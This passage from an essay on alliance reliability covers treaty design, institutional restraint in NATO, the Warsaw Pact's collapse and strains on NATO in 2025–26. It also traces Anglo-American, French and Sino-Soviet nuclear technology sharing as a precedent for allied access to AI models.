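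That should reassure allies who worry about the next American election, but only about whether their treaties will survive. A new president can make an alliance much less valuable without ending it. When Washington cut its allies off from AI models in June 2026, it left their defence treaties in place, so researchers using these methods would not record the cutoff.

Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren’t More Reliable Alliance Partners*, doubt that democracy itself makes allies more reliable. They argue that reliability depends on a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to go back on its promises. A state that rarely has a chance to break its word will look trustworthy whatever its form of government. They cite Poland, which raised its military budget by 60% after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, even though President Biden had promised to defend every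 inch of NATO territory. The increase is evidence that Poland doubted the promise, but it doesn't show that the doubts were justified. Their broader argument is more persuasive, because democracies tend to write cautious treaties with each other. These treaties more often require only consultation or limit when members must fight, which makes them easier to honor.

### Copying the leader's alliance

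Kuo argues in *Following the Leader* that most governments copy the terms of their alliances, although studies of treaty terms usually assume that governments choose them to suit their own circumstances. In any given year about 75% of states follow the same basic alliance design, which Kuo traces to the main alliance of the state that won the last major war. Some of the copied terms plainly did not suit the states that adopted them. Colombia and Ecuador signed a pact in 1864 that fixed the naval forces each would send, although neither had a functioning navy. In 1950 the Arab League copied NATO's mutual defence clause and went on to create a joint command, although its members distrusted each other too much to plan operations together.

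Kuo describes two motives for copying. States allied with a member of the leading alliance want the same terms as that member's other partners, because weaker terms would suggest that they are a lower priority. States further from the leading alliance copy to gain status. Kuo doubts that dominant powers simply impose their design, since no state has belonged to more than 15.4% of the alliances in any period.

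If alliances tend to adopt similar designs in the same periods, the results on issue linkage are harder to interpret. In Kuo's data, non-military cooperation was common from 1815 to 1866 and again after 1945, and only about 4% of alliances collapsed in those periods. Linkage could appear to protect alliances only because it was common when they were stable for other reasons. Leeds and Savun do not control for historical period in their main model, so they cannot rule this out.

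Kuo's percentages probably exaggerate how uniform treaties are, because they count every pair of allies separately. NATO's twelve founders count as 66 pairs, while a treaty between two states counts as one. The share of alliances with a coordinating body jumped from 9% in 1946 to 91% in 1948, before NATO existed. Much of the jump may be due to the Rio Pact of 1947, whose roughly twenty members in the Americas formed about 190 pairs. Leeds and Savun counted each treaty once and found much more variety. Of the treaties they studied, 47% included non-military cooperation and 33% required some peacetime military coordination.

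There is stronger evidence that allies compare their terms. In the 1950s the United States set up separate pacts for Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and regional members of both demanded commitments like NATO's. Washington offered weapons, money and training instead, in some cases more than it gave its European partners. Kuo reports that the members still doubted the American commitment because the promises were weaker. Allies may react the same way to AI. If Washington guarantees Britain access to its models by treaty and offers Japan or South Korea only a generous supply, they may take the difference as a sign that they rank lower.

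## Institutions that restrain the strongest member

The treaty data leave out NATO, which has outlasted the Soviet Union by 35 years. Many scholars attribute its survival to its institutions, meaning its councils, joint commands and established ways of making decisions. Some go further and argue that institutions can restrain even the strongest member, and that weaker allies accept its lead because of that restraint.

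### Ikenberry's bargain

The winner of a major war suddenly has far more power than its neighbours. According to *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2001), it can dominate them, abandon them, or try to build an order they will support. To build such an order, it must convince the weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

The strongest member of an alliance can accept limits on its freedom, such as a duty to consult before it acts. Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. The leader gives up some immediate gains, and in return the weaker states join institutions whose rules it largely wrote, so it does not have to coerce them in every dispute. If the institutions last, they preserve those rules after the leader's advantage fades. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, which limits what a party can do after winning an election. The losers can accept defeat because their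 losses are limited and temporary.

A hypothetical example shows when both sides would want this bargain. A leader and its allies divide a benefit of 1 every year, which is worth 10 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. While its lead lasts, the leader could seize 0.8 a year, but the resulting quarrels would reduce each side's benefit by 0.1 a year. After the lead ends, the leader would get 0.4 a year and its allies 0.6. If the lead will last five years, domination is worth about 5.2 to the leader and just under 4 to its allies. An institution that permanently fixed the leader's share at 0.6 and the allies' share at 0.4 would be worth 6 to the leader and 4 to the allies, so both should accept it.

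If the lead lasted only three years, the allies would do better to refuse the bargain and wait. If it lasted eleven years or more, the leader would do better to dominate, unless the allies accepted a smaller share. A government that expects its lead in AI to last therefore has less reason to restrain itself than one that expects rivals to catch up. Even the five-year bargain is hard to enforce, because the institution has to hold the leader to it in the early years and the allies in the later ones.

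Ikenberry expects binding institutions to work best between democracies and after wars that leave one state far ahead, because that state can give up immediate gains for later ones and the others have more to fear from it. He finds only traces of such an order after 1815, when a proposed general guarantee failed mainly because the powers could not make binding commitments. The most visible obstacle was the eccentric personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander of Russia. The fullest example is the post-1945 order. Between 1944 and 1951, the United States led the founding of the United Nations, the Bretton Woods economic institutions, NATO and a security treaty with Japan.

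The settlement of 1919 fits Ikenberry's theory less well. Most of the Western victors were democracies and Europeans wanted an American commitment, but the bargain failed. Ikenberry blames Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and a series of missed opportunities. He may be right, but the theory has only three main cases, and it is weaker if one of them has to be explained by a president's personality.

### What does the binding

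Consultation gives allies early warning of a decision and a chance to change it. Ikenberry adds that the openness of American politics gives foreign governments "voice opportunities", meaning they can see a policy taking shape and lobby against it. *Institutional Assets and Adaptability* (Wallander, 2000) describes NATO's silence procedure, in which the secretary-general's office circulates a proposal that will go ahead unless a member objects. Members dislike objecting, so these proposals tend to pass. The procedure helps a small state pass a proposal that the United States mildly dislikes, but it also helps the United States pass one that a small state doubts.

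Joint command makes it harder for members to plan wars separately. When West Germany joined NATO in 1955, it agreed not to create a general staff, which effectively placed its forces under NATO's supreme commander. The United States accepted no comparable limit. For most purposes, members' forces stayed under national command, and governments assigned particular units to NATO for specific tasks. Ikenberry concedes that Washington tried to lock other states in while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". American troops in Germany were good evidence that the United States would not abandon its allies, but they did little to stop it from dominating them.

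As an alliance develops, its members also lose more by leaving. Rafferty (2000), in *Alliances as Institutions*, argues that institutions link more issues together and give members better information, and a state that leaves gives up both. Institutions also let a dissatisfied member protect its interests from inside, so it will usually try to repair the alliance or reduce its own role before leaving. France reduced its role in 1966 by leaving NATO's integrated command. Walt points out that France could do so safely because the American commitment to the rest of Europe protected it anyway.

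### Can the strongest state simply leave?

The main objection is that a state strong enough to write the rules can also break them. Glaser (2019) argues that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its own use of force when the stakes are high enough. If so, institutions would fail in the cases that allies fear most. He thinks the Soviet threat explains the basics of NATO's Cold War cohesion well without any theory of binding. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of postwar settlements but doubts that interlocking institutions effectively limit a hegemon.

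A dominant state may ignore its partners even when the stakes are low. In *NATO Expansion*, the realist Kenneth Waltz argues that the absence of serious threats gave the United States wide latitude after the Cold War. His example is Bosnia, where he says Washington failed to respond to genocidal war until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an election issue.

Defenders of institutions reply that even a hegemon loses by leaving, because states have already paid to create their institutions and keeping them is cheaper than building new ones. If a joint headquarters costs 50 to set up and 5 a year to run, and yields 15 a year against a dangerous enemy, it is worth building. If the enemy disappears and the yield drops to 7, nobody would build it, because a net gain of 2 a year is worth only 20 at the discount rate used above, less than the setup cost. But members who already have a headquarters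 will keep it, since it still yields more than it costs to run. This is usually called a sunk-cost argument, although it depends on the price of a replacement and not on the money already spent.

Domestic politics can also make leaving an alliance harder. Walt observes that a large alliance bureaucracy produces officers, officials and analysts whose careers depend on it and who will resist closing it. Legislatures can limit a president's power to withdraw. In December 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing from NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

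It is unclear whether the courts would enforce that law. President Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan without asking Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge from Senator Barry Goldwater and other members. Glaser's objection therefore still holds, but for fewer disputes than it first seems to. Most quarrels between allies are over trade, bases or budgets, and moderate barriers to leaving may be enough to keep a leader in the alliance during them.

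### Assets that outlast their purpose

Wallander argues that an alliance's survival depends on what its institutions can do. The cost of replacing them cannot by itself explain which alliances survive, because the Warsaw Pact was also expensive to build and still dissolved. She borrows the idea of asset specificity from economics. An asset is specific if it is much more useful for one purpose or partner than for any other. A naval base in the western Pacific is fairly specific, while an aircraft carrier can go wherever a navy needs it. An alliance's assets include its rules, staffs and procedures as well as its weapons.

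Some of an alliance's assets are useful only against a particular enemy and lose their value when that enemy disappears. Others reduce mistrust between members, and may be needed with or without an enemy. General assets, such as a planning staff or an agreed way of making decisions, can serve many purposes. Wallander studied only NATO, but her categories also help compare it with the Warsaw Pact.

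| Purpose of the asset | NATO | Warsaw Pact |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting the main enemy | Nuclear weapons in Europe; large forces near the inner German border | Large armoured forces for a war in central Europe |
| Managing mistrust between members | Multinational commands; no West German general staff; civilian control of armed forces | Soviet garrisons, which secured Moscow's control over its allies |
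| Many different tasks | Permanent council and civilian staff; joint planning, logistics and communications | Joint command under Soviet officers; common equipment, mostly of Soviet design |

If Wallander is right, we would expect NATO to have discarded the assets it had built for the Soviet threat and found new uses for the rest, and it largely did. The United States cut its forces in Europe from 325,000 to 100,000, and NATO reduced its shorter-range nuclear weapons there by 80%. NATO's council and integrated command took on peacekeeping in Bosnia.

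The change was slow. In 1992 and 1993 NATO had planned and trained only for collective defence, and many of its officers and officials were reluctant to do anything else. It began enforcing a no-fly zone in 1993, carried out air strikes in 1994 and 1995, and sent a peacekeeping force after the Dayton agreement. It planned these missions through the process it had developed against the Soviet Union. A member raised the matter in the council, the military committee drew up a plan, and governments decided on the plan.

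NATO also opened its exercises to former enemies through its Partnership for Peace programme. Its military headquarters had to share technical standards it had kept secret from those countries for forty years, because joint exercises would not work if one army's fuel hoses did not fit another's vehicles.

Wallander's evidence has limits. She interviewed fifteen American officials and one analyst who had worked on NATO policy, and they had some reason to think well of their own work. She acknowledges that one successful case cannot explain why other institutions fail. The dissertation *When NATO adapts* is less positive about NATO's record, finding it more adaptable than other international institutions, but only for limited periods and often with smaller changes than people had hoped for.

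### Why the Warsaw Pact did not survive

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, and Rafferty notes that its members ended it at the earliest opportunity. The pact had a joint command and more standardised equipment than NATO, which Poland or Hungary could in principle have used for peacekeeping, so a shortage of general assets does not explain its end very well. But the command answered to Moscow, the power they most wanted to get away from. General assets help an alliance survive only if its members still want to use them together.

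Walt gives more weight to leadership. A strong leader can hold an alliance together by paying more than its share, rewarding loyalty or threatening allies who stray. Both superpowers used all these methods, and the Soviet Union even overthrew governments in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Such leadership works only while the leader wants the alliance and has the resources to maintain it. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force to keep communist governments in power, and little else held the Warsaw Pact together.

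The superpowers' treatment of departing allies is probably the best evidence that the United States was more restrained than the Soviet Union. When France left NATO's command and told American forces to leave its territory, the United States withdrew them, but the Soviet Union stopped Hungary from leaving the Warsaw Pact. The cases aren't equivalent, because France remained in the North Atlantic Treaty. Glaser could also reasonably answer that the stakes for Washington were too low to test its restraint.

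Walt also thinks shared political values help alliances last, although he is wary of politicians' speeches about community, since communist leaders spoke of "socialist fraternity" too. Thies gives shared democracy a larger role, arguing that democracies may disagree but do not fear one another, and that they need one another's approval.

In the 1990s NATO had useful institutions, a committed leader and democratic members, so its survival could not show which of these mattered most. The years after January 2025 are a better test, because the United States became less committed while the institutions stayed much the same.

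Walt warned in 1997 that institutions can hide an alliance's decline. Ministers may keep meeting and issuing bland statements on schedule while their countries' interests drift apart, and they may discover this only when they need the alliance.

### NATO under strain in 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump's second administration openly rejected the bargain Ikenberry had described. At his confirmation hearing in January 2025, the incoming secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said that the postwar order no longer served the United States. According to the Asian Century Institute's *After the unravelling*, the average American tariff rose from about 2.4% that month to 17.9% by November, and allies learned that American protection depended on economic concessions. Rediker writes in *Is Trump reshaping the world order* that the administration treats long-standing relationships as transactions instead of real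 commitments.

NATO continued to function, but increasingly on American terms. On the way to its summit in The Hague in June 2025, Trump told reporters that there were many definitions of Article 5, the treaty's mutual defence clause. The members then agreed to work towards spending 5% of national income on defence and related needs by 2035, as he had demanded. They probably did so both to meet a new threat from Russia and because the weaker members feared abandonment.

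The dispute over Greenland was a more serious test. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, which is a founding member of NATO. Trump had refused since January 2025 to rule out taking it by force. On 17 January 2026 he threatened eight European allies, all of which had sent small military contingents to the island, with tariffs of 10%, rising to 25% in June, that would last until the United States could buy it. On 21 January he ruled out force in a speech at Davos, and after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariff threat and announced the outline of a deal.

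NATO's institutions did not prevent its strongest member from demanding another member's territory. They also could not have organised a defence of Greenland against the United States, because the council acts by consensus and the United States sits on it. The episode is hard to reconcile with Thies's claim that democracies do not fear one another. A month before the tariff threat, Danish military intelligence had warned in its annual assessment that the United States no longer ruled out using force, even against allies.

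Trump did back down, but he faced several pressures at once. The European Union was considering tariffs on €93 billion of American goods, American share prices had fallen sharply, and some Republicans in Congress opposed him. Rutte gave him a way to retreat. It is impossible to say which of these mattered most. NATO probably helped by providing a go-between Trump trusted, while the threat of retaliation came from the European Union, which the United States does not belong to and cannot veto.

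Domestic constraints limited what the administration could do openly more clearly than what it could do gradually. Ikenberry told Maben (2026), in *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0*, that NATO would survive Trump's term unless Congress decided otherwise, but that the president could "hollow it out". An alliance can lose much of its value through troop cuts or doubts about whether help would come. No law can make a president's promise to fight believable, but Congress did anticipate troop cuts. A defence law of December 2025 requires the Pentagon to justify any plan to keep fewer than 76,000 American troops in Europe for more than 45 days.

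*Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) describes how the United States left other institutions, withdrawing from United Nations bodies and from agreements on climate and human rights. These departures support the objection that a hegemon can leave, and they suggest that it may do so even when little is at stake. They also suggest that NATO's legal protection and its many supporters in Washington made some difference, although the comparison is loose because NATO matters far more to American security.

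Ikenberry published the essay *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* in 2018, but in February 2026 he told Maben that the order's collapse had become more likely. He still expected most of the institutions to last, partly because middle powers wanted them. CISAC's *Don’t Give Up on Global Order*, published in June 2026, also argues that the order can recover, though it acknowledges a growing consensus in the United States that the order is dead.

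The lasting damage may be to trust. Ikenberry points out that allies now know voters can return a president like Trump to office, and he thinks polarised societies find it harder to make international commitments. Allies might therefore not believe a later president who sincerely offered strategic restraint. Ikenberry suggests that Congress would need to take back some control over tariffs and security policy to make American promises credible again. This implies that the institutions restraining the United States are mostly American ones, which allies can lobby but not vote in.

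### Many allies or one at a time

At Davos on 20 January 2026, the day before Trump withdrew his tariff threat, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together. He argued that countries that negotiate alone with a hegemon do so from weakness and end up competing with each other to be the most accommodating. If he is right, weaker allies should prefer a single institution with many members to separate treaties with the leader.

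The record only partly supports his argument. America's bilateral alliances with Japan and South Korea outlived the Cold War, just as NATO did, while the eight-member Southeast Asia Treaty Organization dissolved in 1977. Having many members is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for an alliance to last.

The number of members matters more for how much say weaker allies have. In a multilateral alliance, the other members can see pressure on one of them and resist it together, as the Europeans did over Greenland. In a bilateral committee, the weaker state can object, but no other ally is there to support it. Multilateral alliances can also get stronger legal protection. The 2023 law on withdrawal covers NATO but not the treaties with Japan and South Korea. But a large alliance that decides by consensus lets its strongest member block any joint response to its own conduct, so the other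 allies may need a second forum without it.

Leeds and Savun found more treaty violations in alliances with closer military integration, which seems to contradict the case for institutions. Distrust between the partners may explain this. Leppo argues in *Crafting Commitment* that states choose how closely to integrate in order to manage their fears of abandonment and entrapment. Turney (2017) expects unequal allies to build institutions more often and more deeply than equal ones, because the stronger state gains influence abroad and the weaker one gains protection.

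Distrust remains a possible but unproven explanation. NATO's long life does not by itself refute the treaty data, since the Warsaw Pact was also highly integrated and its members abandoned it. Leeds and Savun also measured features such as joint commands and bases, which differ from what Ikenberry thinks restrains a leader. A joint command can give a weaker ally a real part in decisions, or it can put that ally's army under the leader's control.

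Integration has also left NATO's weaker members dependent on the United States for equipment. Wallander noted in 2000 that the Europeans had chosen not to build large navies or fleets of transport aircraft because they expected the Americans to provide them. If Washington did withdraw its support from NATO, the other members could keep the alliance's council, planning procedures and technical standards fairly cheaply, but replacing the American ships and aircraft would take many years.

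## How allies shared, and refused to share, nuclear weapons technology

NATO's European members chose to rely on American ships and transport aircraft, but they had less choice about nuclear weapons. In 1945 only the United States had them, and in 1946 Congress made it a crime to share nuclear secrets. The American monopoly is the closest precedent for one ally gaining a decisive technology. Britain, the ally that lost most, had helped to invent that technology.

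### The Quebec Agreement

In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible. The Americans had more laboratories but less urgency, and Roosevelt soon proposed a joint project. The British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. A year later the Americans had launched the Manhattan Project, and Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Britain now had to ask for the partnership it had passed up, and it had less to offer. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called its early research "a dwindling asset".

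Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), contains these terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would pass information to third parties without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what Britain received of any industrial or commercial benefits after the war.
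- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would agree the work programme, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

Scientists working on the same problems could exchange information fully, but the committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants. Britain would need this knowledge most if it ever wanted to make bombs at home.

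The consent clause gave the weaker ally a veto over the use of a weapon that the stronger ally was mostly paying for. Britain formally agreed to the bomb's use against Japan in July 1945. It never tried to refuse, so nobody knows whether the United States would have respected a veto.

Canada did not sign the agreement, but its minister C. D. Howe sat on the committee with three Americans and two Britons. Canada supplied uranium and hosted a research laboratory in Montreal. QOSHE's *What a Cold War Nuclear Reactor Can Teach us About Canada’s Quantum Future* (2026) recounts that the Canadian teams kept working on heavy water and natural uranium when the Americans restricted allied access in 1943. Canada later built the first reactor outside the United States. It never built a bomb, and it sold nearly all its uranium to the Americans.

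### How Congress ended the exchange

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan until both governments decided to end it. Roosevelt told nobody in his government. In November 1945 his successor, Harry Truman, signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, that promised "full and effective cooperation".

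The two sides soon disagreed about what those words meant. Arneson, a State Department official, summarised the dispute in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee thought Britain was entitled to information that would help it build plants because it had given up its own wartime projects. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. Attlee asked King to support the British reading, but according to papers published by the State Department (1946), King declined.

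Congress then settled the matter with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also created a category of "restricted data" covering how to make weapons and their materials. Anyone who passed on such data intending to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

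An international agreement could override the act if the Senate approved it as a treaty or if Congress approved it later, but only if the governments made it after the act became law. The Quebec Agreement did not qualify because it was already three years old when the act became law and was an executive agreement, which a president makes without Congress.

Senate approval of the Quebec Agreement in 1943 would not have fully protected Britain, because under American law a later act of Congress overrides even a treaty. But Congress would then have had to break the promise knowingly. It did not learn of the agreement until 1947. Attlee, who had been deputy prime minister when Churchill signed it, told Parliament in 1954 that even Britain's War Cabinet had heard only that some agreement existed, according to Hansard (1954), the record of parliamentary debates.

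Churchill showed McMahon the text of the agreement in January 1952. An encyclopedia entry, *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, quotes the senator's reply: "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." That was probably too generous to Congress. The original bill was fairly open to scientific exchange, but Brown explains that news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, which broke in February 1946 while Congress was considering the bill, strengthened the members who wanted secrecy. The section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". When leading senators learned of the agreement, they were appalled that Britain had a veto over American bombs.

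### Britain builds its own

Britain still had one thing the Americans needed, uranium ore. Under an interim deal of July 1946, it received half of the ore available to the two countries. It had no plants to use the ore in, so its stocks grew while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a new arrangement called the *modus vivendi*. Britain gave up its veto and most of the ore. In return the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their law allowed, so what Britain received would depend on American goodwill. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans interpreted these terms more strictly than the British wanted.

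Britain had already decided not to depend on American goodwill. At a secret meeting in January 1947, a few ministers approved a British bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain also feared the Soviet Union, but Brown concludes that it distrusted the United States too and wanted to remain a great power.

The loss of the veto soon mattered. In late 1950, during the Korean War, Attlee flew to Washington for reassurance about the atomic bomb. Truman told him he had not authorised its use and was ready to promise to seek British consent before he did. His secretary of state, Dean Acheson, stopped him, and Attlee went home without a firm written commitment.

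Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. Sir Leonard Owen, one of its nuclear engineers, later said that the McMahon Act had helped the programme by making the British think for themselves (quoted in UK Defence Journal). But the test did not reopen the exchange of nuclear information with the United States, as some British officials had hoped. In November the United States tested a thermonuclear device, the forerunner of the hydrogen bomb, and Britain was a generation behind again. Churchill's government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too.

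Spies had meanwhile given the Americans a good reason to keep nuclear secrets from Britain. In February 1950 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in its programme, who had passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to Moscow. Donald Maclean, who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, defected the following year. Allies that ask for sensitive technology have to show that they can protect it, which Britain could not do in 1950.

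### Why the United States shared again in 1958

On 2 July 1958 Congress amended its atomic energy law, and the next day the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. The agreement let them exchange weapon designs and, after a 1959 amendment, nuclear materials and non-nuclear parts. Britain's nuclear capability, the Soviet launch of Sputnik and the repair of relations after the Suez crisis all helped bring about these changes. The order of events gives some idea of how much each mattered.

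Relations reached their lowest point in late 1956, when the United States refused to support the British and French attack on Egypt and nuclear talks stopped. Harold Macmillan, who had worked with Eisenhower during the war, became prime minister in January 1957. The two men met in Bermuda that March and agreed in principle to station American Thor missiles in Britain. Relations had largely recovered by the spring. This was probably necessary for the United States to share weapon designs, but it was not enough, since it had brought Britain only missiles under joint control.

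The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, showing that it had rockets powerful enough to reach the United States. Within a week Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to suggest pooling their efforts, and on 25 October they issued a declaration promising closer scientific collaboration. Sputnik best explains this timing. It also made Congress more receptive to loosening the McMahon Act, which Eisenhower had long thought unfair to allies. His earlier attempts to loosen it had achieved little for Britain.

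Britain's first thermonuclear tests, in May and June 1957, had disappointing yields of about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons. Its first full success, at 1.8 megatons, came on 8 November, two weeks after the October declaration, so the hydrogen bomb cannot have caused the declaration in any simple way. Britain's nuclear capability mattered more for what Congress then allowed. The amendment (U.S. Congress, 1958) let the president share weapon designs only with a nation that had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The congressional committee responsible explained that a few tests would not be enough and that a country needed its own laboratories, factories and test site, a standard only Britain met.

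Sputnik seems to explain when the United States resumed sharing nuclear weapons technology, and capability and trust together explain why it shared so much with Britain alone. Its treatment of other allies is a rough check on this. West Germany was on good terms with Washington and had at least as much reason to fear Soviet missiles, but that was not enough. It had no weapons programme and received a much narrower agreement, as did Canada, the Netherlands, Greece and Turkey. Capability was not enough either, since France tested a bomb in 1960 and a hydrogen bomb in 1968 but never got terms like Britain's.

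The condition also had an awkward effect. It offered most help to allies that had already done what American policy was meant to discourage.

### What the agreement gave Britain

The new agreement avoided the legal weakness of the 1943 agreement. The amended law required the president to find that each proposed exchange would help the common defence without unreasonable risk. The ally had to be contributing substantially to mutual defence and to guarantee that it would not pass on what it received. Congress then had a set period to review the agreement and could block it, so it could not later claim that it had never seen the terms. This period was normally sixty days, but thirty in 1958.

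The exchange moved quickly, and by September 1958 the Americans had described nine weapons to British scientists. Britain later adapted one of them, the Mark 28, for its own bombers. British officials recalled that the Americans were surprised by how much the British scientists knew. Their knowledge made the exchange less one-sided, although Britain received far more than it gave.

A public agreement to share information did not guarantee a steady supply of it. American officials needed new presidential approval to release new kinds of information. According to one British participant, no president gave any between 1965 and about 1971, and the technical discussions dried up or kept to subjects already approved. This did not break any American promise. An ally with a right to an exchange therefore also needs to ask who decides which information is shared.

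Britain became more dependent on American missiles as it learned more about American warheads. In 1960 it cancelled its own ballistic missile and planned to buy the American Skybolt, which bombers would launch in flight. The United States cancelled Skybolt in late 1962 because it was expensive and had done badly in tests. This resembles the hold-up problem, since Britain had given up its alternative before the supplier backed out, though Washington was not trying to extract anything. Macmillan met President Kennedy at Nassau that December and obtained Polaris missiles for British submarines. Britain assigned the submarines to NATO but kept the right to use them alone when its supreme national interests were at stake.

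The Nassau deal also affected allies outside it. According to a record of the talks (National Security Archive, 1962), Macmillan told the Americans that the main allies understood the partnership as "a kind of founder company". He added that a new agreement would have no effect on Britain's negotiations to join the European Common Market. Less than a month later, French president Charles de Gaulle vetoed British membership. De Gaulle had other objections, including British farm policy and ties to the Commonwealth, but Nassau supported his argument that Britain was too close to Washington.

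The 1958 agreement is still in force. Its provisions on transferring equipment and materials used to expire unless the governments renewed them, and the White House's *Letter to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2024) sent Congress an amendment to make them permanent. The change protects Britain from a president who might refuse to renew them, but it also removes a regular occasion for reviewing the terms. Leeds and Savun's results suggest such reviews can be useful to allies.

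### NATO's answers for allies without weapons

Most NATO members had no nuclear weapons, and American law forbade giving them any. They still expected nuclear weapons to be used on their territory if war came. From the late 1950s, the alliance tried several ways of giving them a say in decisions about their use.

Under **dual control**, the ally owned or operated the missile or aircraft, while American forces kept custody of the warhead. Launching a Thor missile from Britain, for example, required one key held by a British officer and another held by an American. An ally could therefore stop a launch from its own missiles or aircraft, but it could not order one. It had no veto over the thousands of American weapons elsewhere.

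American custody of the nuclear weapons in Europe was weak at first. In 1960 members of Congress touring European bases found German aircraft on alert, loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry with a rifle. The United States then developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters a code. The locks gave Washington firmer control over the weapons and made it safer to leave them with allies.

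Dual control did not stop the United States from withdrawing the weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The Turkish government shared control of their use but did not know about the deal. It agreed to their removal the next year because it believed they were simply obsolete.

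In 1960 American officials proposed the Multilateral Force, a nuclear force that allies would own jointly. By 1963 the plan was for 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles, with crew from at least three countries on each ship. The main purpose was to give West Germany a respectable nuclear role so that it would not want its own bomb. A destroyer sailed with a mixed crew for over a year to show that the idea could work at sea.

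The scheme failed over control. Washington intended to keep a veto over firing, so allies would have paid for a large part of the fleet without gaining the power to use it. Giving up the veto would have required a change in American law and alarmed everyone who feared German control of nuclear weapons. Britain was reluctant, France was hostile, and the Soviet Union objected that the force would spread nuclear weapons. West Germany was the only large ally that strongly wanted it. President Johnson stopped pressing the others in December 1964, and the allies gradually abandoned the plan.

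NATO created the Nuclear Planning Group, a committee of defence ministers, in December 1966. It gave members information about American weapons and a part in writing the guidelines for their use, but no vote on whether to fire them. The group met more of the allies' needs than a fleet would have, at far lower cost. British and German ministers drafted the paper behind NATO's 1969 guidelines for the first use of short-range nuclear weapons. Those guidelines mattered greatly to West Germany because many of the weapons would have exploded there.

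The group's success is hard to measure because no war ever tested whether the Americans would follow the guidelines. West Germany signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, which suggests that it could accept consultation in place of a weapon. But it also had little choice, since neither superpower would have tolerated a German bomb.

### France chooses its own force

France had begun work towards a bomb before de Gaulle returned to power in June 1958, and before the new Anglo-American agreement. Its exclusion from that agreement therefore cannot have caused the French programme, although it did make France's lower rank very clear. That September de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France jointly direct Western strategy, including decisions on nuclear weapons. Eisenhower turned him down. After Nassau, Kennedy offered France Polaris missiles as well, but France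 had neither the submarines nor the warheads to use them, and de Gaulle refused.

De Gaulle's main argument for a French bomb was that the United States might abandon France. Once Soviet missiles could reach American cities, he doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris. A French arsenal would be much smaller than the American one, but a French president would decide when to use it.

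In March 1966 de Gaulle told Johnson that France would withdraw from NATO's integrated command, and he gave foreign forces about a year to leave France. NATO moved its military headquarters from near Paris to Belgium. The alliance adapted fairly well. Without France taking part, the other members could agree in 1967 on a strategy France had opposed, which relied less on early nuclear use. French and NATO commanders also agreed that year on how they might fight together.

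American policy towards the French bomb later softened. In the 1970s American scientists began quietly telling their French counterparts whether they were taking the right approach. France returned to the integrated command in 2009, but it has never joined the Nuclear Planning Group.

France is now the state with something to share. *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* (Marcuz, 2026) describes a new policy of "forward deterrence" that is meant to complement American protection. By October 2026 the policy had ten European partners, who could take part in exercises, according to *France Expands Nuclear Deterrence Initiative to 10 European Partners* (EconoTimes). France keeps sole authority over any use, so it is asking its partners to accept much the same arrangement that de Gaulle rejected when he refused to rely on a weapon controlled by another country's president.

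### The Soviet promise to China

The Soviet Union and China had been allies since 1950. In October 1957 Moscow secretly promised to give China a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. Khrushchev had survived an attempt to remove him that summer, and he wanted Mao Zedong's support at a conference of communist parties in November.

The allies soon quarrelled over who was in charge. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a joint submarine fleet and a shared naval radio station in China, which Mao took as an attempt to control the Chinese coast. That August China shelled islands held by Taiwan, and Khrushchev feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. He was also negotiating a ban on nuclear tests with Washington and London. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote to Beijing that it would not deliver the bomb. The following summer it recalled all its experts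 from China, well over a thousand people.

Britain and China both built bombs even after their allies cut off help. Britain tested one about six years after the McMahon Act, and China tested one in October 1964, a little over five years after the Soviet letter. Both had learned a good deal before the help stopped. The Soviet Union, for example, had supplied China with a research reactor, training and equipment for enriching uranium.

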